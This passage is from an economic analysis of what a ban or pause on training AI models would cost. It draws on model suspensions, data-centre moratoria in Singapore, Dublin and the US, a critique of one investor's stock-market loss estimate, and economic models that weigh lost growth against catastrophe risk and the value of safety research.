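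| US civilian agencies, 2026 | Claude | OpenAI's models, including an older one | One working day at three departments |
| The Pentagon, 2026 | Claude | OpenAI, Google and xAI models under test | More than three months |
| All users of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic's newest public model | Mostly the older Claude Opus 4.8 | Within a day |

Most of these users switched quickly because a rival model was already on sale. But a company may change models in an afternoon and then spend months correcting what the new one does badly.

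### Losing only the newest model

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the closest parallel to a training ban, because users lost a new model but kept older ones. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company disabled the model for everyone and left most of its other models available. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July.

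*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who used only Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Hua measured how often the programmers' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) were merged within seven days.

This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than during the suspension, with a 95% range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The former Fable users did not slow down either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned.

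The result is good evidence that losing a new model for 19 days does little immediate harm, but it is a weaker guide to a longer loss for three reasons. Programmers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short to reorganise their work around it. About 93% of their pull requests already succeeded before its release, which left little room for improvement. In the sample Hua checked, programmers had also approved 95% of the successful changes themselves, so the success rate measures their satisfaction and is weak evidence of quality or time saved.

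Hua also examined ordinary model upgrades between February and September 2026, which help with the first weakness because nobody lost access. Programmers who switched to a new model completed 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (range: 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more). Hua suspects that programmers mostly give AI tasks the older model can already do. If so, a better model becomes valuable only once people trust it with harder work, which may take months.

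Small missed gains could also add up over a long ban. If each upgrade raised programmers' output by 2.4% and developers released three a year, the fifteen upgrades over five years would raise output by 43%. The data are also consistent with zero effect, in which case programmers would lose nothing by this measure.

Evidence on successive generations of AI coding tools makes an effect of zero unlikely. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer raised the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. Finished work, measured by the number of projects, rose by only 50%.

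Developers built these agents by improving both the models and the software around them, and a ban would stop only some of that progress. Programmers would probably lose one or two upgrades they would hardly miss if a ban lasted a few months, but a ban of several years could keep them from getting the next kind of tool.

### Singapore's halt and the boom in Johor

Governments have also limited the data centres that AI runs in. In 2019, when data centres were straining its scarce land and electricity, Singapore stopped approving new ones. It ended the moratorium in January 2022 but continued to ration permits. In 2023, it chose four applicants to share about 80 megawatts of new capacity, compared with the roughly 1,400 megawatts already running.

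Data-centre space in Singapore became very scarce. In 2023, the property firm CBRE reported vacancy there below 2% and monthly rents of $300 to $450 per kilowatt, the highest of any market it surveyed. Chicago had the lowest rents, at $115 to $125. An H100 and its share of the server need about 1.3 kilowatts, so a company would pay roughly $4,000 more a year to house the chip in Singapore than in Chicago. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the extra cost is about 23% of its annual rental income.

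The moratorium caused only part of this gap. Land and power are expensive in Singapore anyway, and vacancy in the largest American markets also fell below 2% in 2025 without a comparable halt, because demand grew faster than supply. But the moratorium did help those who already owned data centres in Singapore, since nobody could build new ones to compete with them.

Many companies built across the border from Singapore instead, in the Malaysian state of Johor. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021 and more than 1,300 megawatts by 2024, although the 2024 total, from the research firm DC Byte, includes sites still under construction or only planned. Land and power were cheap in Johor, and it was close enough to serve customers in Singapore without a noticeable delay.

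Not all of that investment would otherwise have gone to Singapore. Most of it arrived after the moratorium had formally ended, when companies worldwide were rushing to build data centres for AI and Chinese companies wanted places to rent Nvidia chips legally. Singapore could hardly have found room for 1,300 megawatts in three years even without a moratorium. Its loss was therefore much smaller than Johor's gain.

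Firms can relocate data centres only while a nearby jurisdiction is willing to accept them, and Johor itself later became more selective. A state committee set up in 2024 rejected nearly 30% of applications in its first months, partly to protect water and power supplies.

### Dublin and the American moratoria

Ireland limited grid connections without formally banning data centres. From about 2022, the national grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres in the Dublin area, and the industry expected this to last until 2028. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because operators with existing connection agreements kept expanding. Some operators without agreements sought gas supplies to generate their own power. In December 2025, the energy regulator replaced the freeze with a rule that new data centres must provide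 generation or storage to match their demand.

A limit on new data-centre capacity can take years to affect the amount in use, as it did in Dublin. Capacity in use was still growing after one year because the projects lost to the limit would have opened several years later. A study of the first year alone could have concluded that the limit had no effect.

American limits on new data centres have mostly been local. St. Charles, a city in Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project, and several counties in Georgia and elsewhere also adopted pauses. In 2026, lawmakers in New York and other states proposed statewide moratoriums. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

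That sum includes projects that later won approval or moved, and it covers lawsuits and protests as well as moratoria, so it does not measure lost investment. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large proposed data centre. The developer continued with the same site under the county's authority and changed the cooling system to use less water. Arizona could therefore still get the data centre, though Tucson had lost its influence over the project.

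A national moratorium on data-centre construction, such as the one Senator Sanders proposed, would stop developers from moving projects to other states but not from moving them abroad. Unlike a training ban, it would also keep computing scarce and expensive, as in Singapore.

Training can move even more easily than the services that Singapore's data centres provide. A bank wants its computers nearby so that customers get quick answers, but no customers are waiting on a training run. Johor's building boom therefore suggests that investment could readily leave a country that banned training unilaterally, though moving would not avoid a worldwide ban.

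## How large are the published estimates of the total cost, and do they hold up?

The most explicit published estimate of a training ban's cost assumes an international ban. Peter McCluskey, an investor who owns AI shares, published it in May 2026 on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He made the estimate to protect his own investments and to predict how much political opposition a halt would meet. He calls the measure a pause, but it is a training ban because governments would impose it.

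### McCluskey's model of a two-year ban

In McCluskey's scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then restricts development for two years from the start of 2028, using a threshold at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Spending on training | Falls by 90% |
| AI progress during the ban | A fifth of its normal speed |
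| AI progress after the ban | Half its unrestricted rate, because regulation continues |
| GDP growth without a ban | Rises gradually to 30% a year by 2040 |
| Interest rates in 2029 | About 7% with the ban, 11% with no AI regulation |

The 90% cut is the same guess used in the direct-demand estimate of lost chip orders. The fivefold slowdown is close to what Gundlach's figures imply for models of a fixed size. The other assumptions are much bolder, and McCluskey calls some of his choices "fairly arbitrary".

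| Sector | Value before the ban | Loss at once | Loss after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | $4.50 trillion (56%) | $3.96 trillion (50%) |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | $7.51 trillion (34%) | $5.23 trillion (24%) |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | $2.07 trillion (69%) | $1.92 trillion (64%) |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | $1.74 trillion (44%) | $1.36 trillion (34%) |
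| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | $4.20 trillion (12%) | $0.22 trillion (0.6%) |
| Total | $72 trillion | $20.02 trillion (27.8%) | $12.69 trillion (17.6%) |

The five immediate losses add up to $20.02 trillion, which is 27.8% of $72 trillion, so the sums are consistent. McCluskey expects investors to overreact at first, partly because brokers would force some of them to sell. More than half of the first-year recovery comes from companies outside AI.

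### What drives the result?

The length of the ban has little effect on the estimated loss in this model. A one-year ban lowers the S&P 500 by 27.5% and a four-year ban by 29.6%. Several other assumptions affect it more.

| Assumption varied | Smallest fall in the S&P 500 | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the ban (one to four years) | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Progress allowed afterwards (75% to 30% of the unrestricted rate) | 24.5% | 30.3% |
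| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training runs | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| Importance of AI to economic growth | 22.5% | 31.8% |

McCluskey also projects annual AI revenue to 2040, with and without the ban. The difference totals about $543 trillion before discounting, and almost none of it falls during the ban.

| Source of lost AI revenue, 2028–2040 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two years of the ban | $1.8 trillion | 0.3% |
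| Later years, if revenue grew at its unrestricted rate from the lower level of 2029 | $324 trillion | 60% |
| Slower growth after the ban, because of regulation | $217 trillion | 40% |

Most of the estimated cost therefore comes from strict regulation after the ban ends and from progress never catching up, neither of which a two-year ban would necessarily cause. Progress does not return to full speed in any of McCluskey's published cases.

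His conversion of revenue into share prices is also doubtful. He estimates the present value of the lost revenue at $112 trillion and uses that to calculate an $840 trillion loss in the value of AI companies. That is nearly 12 times the $72 trillion market in his own table. The US stock market is worth a little over $75 trillion, according to Harvard GSAS's *How AI Might Impact the Economy*.

The $840 trillion is 7.5 times the $112 trillion, and the 7.5 looks like a price-to-sales ratio. Investors multiply one year's sales by such a ratio to account for later years. The $112 trillion is a present value, which already includes those years, so multiplying it by the ratio would count them twice. Whatever the reason for the 7.5, the model has to shrink the $840 trillion drastically to produce a 27.8% fall, which may be why large changes in the assumptions change the result so little.

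The growth assumption is the most extreme. If growth rose in a straight line from 3% in 2026 to 30% in 2040, the economy would become about nine times as large. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and 4% to 5% a more reasonable expectation. At 4.5% a year, the economy would not quite double by 2040. They accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but think that messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and weak demand for the extra output would hold growth back.

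McCluskey anticipates this objection, saying that the 30% is mainly his guess at what investors will believe in 2028. That is a fair defence of a share-price forecast, since prices depend on beliefs, but it makes the result weak evidence of how much a ban would reduce output.

### Lost market value and lost output

One of McCluskey's readers objected that he seemed to confuse the stock market with the economy. The reader argued that investors who sell AI shares buy something else, and that over a longer period companies and workers move to other activities too. The writer Matthew Yglesias similarly argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026) that the resources now devoted to AI would otherwise be used elsewhere.

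A fall in share prices reduces spending, but by far less than the fall itself. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, McCluskey's immediate loss of $20 trillion would lower consumption by $540 billion a year, or about 1.6% of US GDP. The loss that remains after a year would lower consumption by about 1% of GDP. Both figures are too high, because foreigners own some of the shares.

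Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the AI boom has added to the US economy. Data-centre construction alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because he assumes that 75% of the extra investment was imported. Including the rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%. If construction fell back and the AI share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman sees "nothing resembling a recession" in these results, though he stresses that they come from one model.

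Under a ban, companies could still build data centres for inference, so construction might not fall as far as it would if the boom ended. But a ban would also hold back future productivity, which Furman leaves out. His figures measure lost demand and are a reasonable guide to the first two years.

The consultancy Capital Economics also expects US growth to slow without a recession if AI investment falls, provided demand for AI services stays firm. It thinks Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment, are more exposed (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)). Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned in October that any slowdown in the AI industry "would be felt across the world", according to The Express Tribune's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026).

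### What would a two-year delay cost in lost growth?

The larger loss is the productivity that better AI would have brought. Its size depends on g, the number of percentage points that AI adds to annual growth. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) found forecasts of g from 0.1 to 30.

| Forecast | AI's effect | Rough value of g |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Budget Office | Productivity 1% higher after a decade | 0.1 |
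| Oxford Economics, central case | US productivity 3.5% higher after a decade | 0.35 |
| Moll and Imas | Growth of 4% to 5% a year, up from about 2% | 2.5 |

The first forecast comes from Fortune (2026), which adds that the budget office called it "highly uncertain". The second comes from Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*. Moll and Imas offer their figure as a baseline, not strictly as a forecast. In scenarios that Anthropic published, AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%. Past data cannot yet show which of these estimates is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far.

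Suppose a two-year ban removes all of AI's contribution to growth while it lasts. Output then ends up 2g percent below its previous path. If the economy makes up the gap over the next two years, the gap averages g over four years, for a total of 4g. If it never does, the loss of 2g repeats every year, and its present value is roughly:

permanent loss ≈ 2g ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

This is about 67g if the discount rate is 3 percentage points above the growth rate. The figures in the table include the gradual build-up of the gap and use the same discounting method for both cases. The dollar figures assume a US GDP of $33 trillion.

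| g | Made up within two years of the ban's end | Never made up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 points | 1.3% of one year's GDP ($0.4 trillion) | 23% ($7.5 trillion) |
| 2.5 points | 9.4% ($3.1 trillion) | 162% ($53 trillion) |

The permanent loss is 17 times the temporary one at either value of g, so whether the economy catches up matters more than the choice between these two growth forecasts. The economy would eventually catch up if AI raised output by a fixed amount and then stopped adding to growth, because a late start would still lead to the same level. It would also catch up if researchers found better training methods during the ban and developers used them all at once afterwards. If AI sped up growth indefinitely, the economy would stay two years behind where it would have been without the ban.

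All four figures are probably too high for a ban on training alone, because businesses would keep adopting existing models, which would preserve part of g. If half of g remained, every loss in the table would halve.

### When is it worth slowing down a risky technology?

The delay calculation counts only lost output. Two well-known economic models weigh such losses against the danger of the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast industries should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. An industry should switch only if:

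αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ ÷ (ρ − gₒ) − (α − d)Qₙ ÷ (ρ − gₙ)]

Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates gₒ and gₙ, and α measures how well the new one suits the industry. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes if so, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The bracket is the value an industry loses if it gets stuck with the new technology. In it, d is the damage and ρ is the discount rate.

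Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20% chance that the new technology can cause a disaster. If it can, the disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, and an industry using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. An industry that switches to the new technology therefore has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck in the first year. If the damage would exactly cancel the new technology's output, a stuck industry loses the old technology's output forever, a loss with a present value of 50 years' output. The expected loss is 0.5% × 50, or a quarter of a year's output, so the new technology would have to be 25% better than the old one to be worth using immediately.

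This requirement becomes easier to meet over time, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In the equation, if the new technology grows 0.6 points faster than the old, the first industries switch after about 18 years and the last after about 40. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth delays full adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's power. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

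Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports caution about using AI, which is different from a ban on training it. One policy they consider would temporarily prohibit AI in the industries where it could do the most harm and let other industries adopt it freely. A training ban would let every industry keep using today's models, even for the most dangerous purposes.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers the risk of human extinction. He asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone, and finds that it should stop when:

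v(c) = g ÷ δ

Here g is the growth AI brings, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar of consumption benefits them less.

How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and tries two levels of risk, which he admits are "completely made up".

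| γ | Years of AI growth, if δ is 1% | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | If δ is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | Stop at once |

At a risk of 2% a year, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below 6. Slower growth makes the acceptable risk much smaller. With the two values of g in the delay calculation, AI is worth running only if the risk is below 0.06% or 0.42% a year. Even the higher limit is less than half the lower risk that Jones tried.

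This answer could change if AI also lengthens lives. In a second version of the model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. With γ at 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. The effect on GDP would therefore greatly understate the harm from a ban that delayed medical progress.

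Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Tom Houlden's extension of the model adds it, and also shows how easily such results can change. In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in his table of optimal pauses, and correcting it revealed worthwhile pauses that the original code had missed.

### Accidents avoided

A full account subtracts the harm a ban would prevent from the output it would cost. Jones values a typical life at about $10 million, or 250 years of consumption. On that valuation, if consumption falls in proportion to GDP, a ban that costs 162% of one year's GDP breaks even by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.65 percentage points. For the smallest loss in the delay table, the break-even reduction is 0.005 points.

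A ban would have to reduce the probability of a smaller disaster by much more to justify its cost. For example, if a powerful model could cause a cyberattack that destroyed 5% of a year's GDP, the ban would have to make that attack 26 percentage points less likely to offset even the smallest estimated loss.

Nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in the risk of extinction, so we can't confirm that a ban would reach the break-even figures, even though they look easy to reach. A ban could also increase the risk, for example by letting less careful developers catch up or by causing a rush when it ended. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even with no weight on future generations. At the lower value of g, two years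 of such spending would cost more than a ban whose losses the economy quickly made up. But this supports a ban only if the ban would reduce the risk as effectively as the spending.

Delay also shortens some lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 124 million in two years. Only some of them would live longer if better AI arrived sooner, and nobody knows how many. Although Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and assumes that superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, he finds that some delay, typically a single-digit number of years, is often worthwhile when the initial risk is high. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting usually achieves little.

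### Smoother job losses

Slower job losses would offset some of the ban's cost. If the harm to workers rises with the square of the number of job losses in a year, spreading the same losses over seven years instead of five lowers it by 29%. If those losses would have cost workers 2% of one year's GDP at the faster pace, the saving is about 0.6% of GDP, or nearly half of the smallest loss in the delay table. This saving depends on the ban spreading the losses out. If employers resumed dismissals at the old pace two years later, workers would gain only the time to prepare.

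### The value of learning before acting

Waiting is also valuable if people learn something that changes what they do next. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn only by seeing that no disaster has happened, and they learn slowly. Two years without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one from 20% to about 18%.

Safety research could teach much more. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that divides its compute between customers, more capable models and safety research. He values a month's pause in developing more capable models by how much it lowers the total danger ahead:

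value of a month = mA − w

A is the danger still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger from running the current model for that month. At the start of his scenario, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a one-month pause reduces the danger by mA − w, or 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. If safety research achieved nothing, m would be zero and the pause would only add danger.

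The pace of safety research therefore depends heavily on how labs use their spare chips. In Gan's scenario, safety research moves about twice as fast as usual if labs give it those chips, and half as fast as usual if they give all their compute to customers. A training ban that did not require safety research would leave labs free to give all their compute to customers.

Gan also estimates what customers would lose under a strict limit on monthly risk and a maximum delay of one year. The cheapest plan of the type he studies puts all compute into safety research for 7.5 months, then resumes development. Over five years, customers lose 4.1% of the value of AI services, but they lose about half of it in the first two years. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose much less under an ordinary training ban, since inference would continue.

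*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports similarly large benefits from a two-year pause that all sides observe. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 6.7% if AI's fastest period of improvement would otherwise last 18 months, and from 87% to 26% if it would last 36 months. If only the leading developer pauses, the chance falls to 29% and 49%, respectively.

These benefits are far less certain than they appear from the figures. Gan takes his 75% from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and fits the productivity of safety research to the same group's judgements, but nobody has measured either quantity. If the chance of catastrophe is assumed to start at 1%, the research can reduce it by at most one percentage point, however productive it is.

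People also learn by building and using new models, and a ban would stop some of that learning. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that the economist Joshua Gans has extended Acemoglu and Lensman's approach to cases where society learns about a technology only by adopting it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two kinds of learning. Restraint today preserves the option of stopping later, but too much restraint prevents people from discovering whether they need to stop. The paper judges in hindsight that the pause proposed in 2023 was premature, because more powerful models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught researchers a great deal. Under a training ban, researchers could still study the models already in use, but they would learn less about dangers that appear only in stronger ones.
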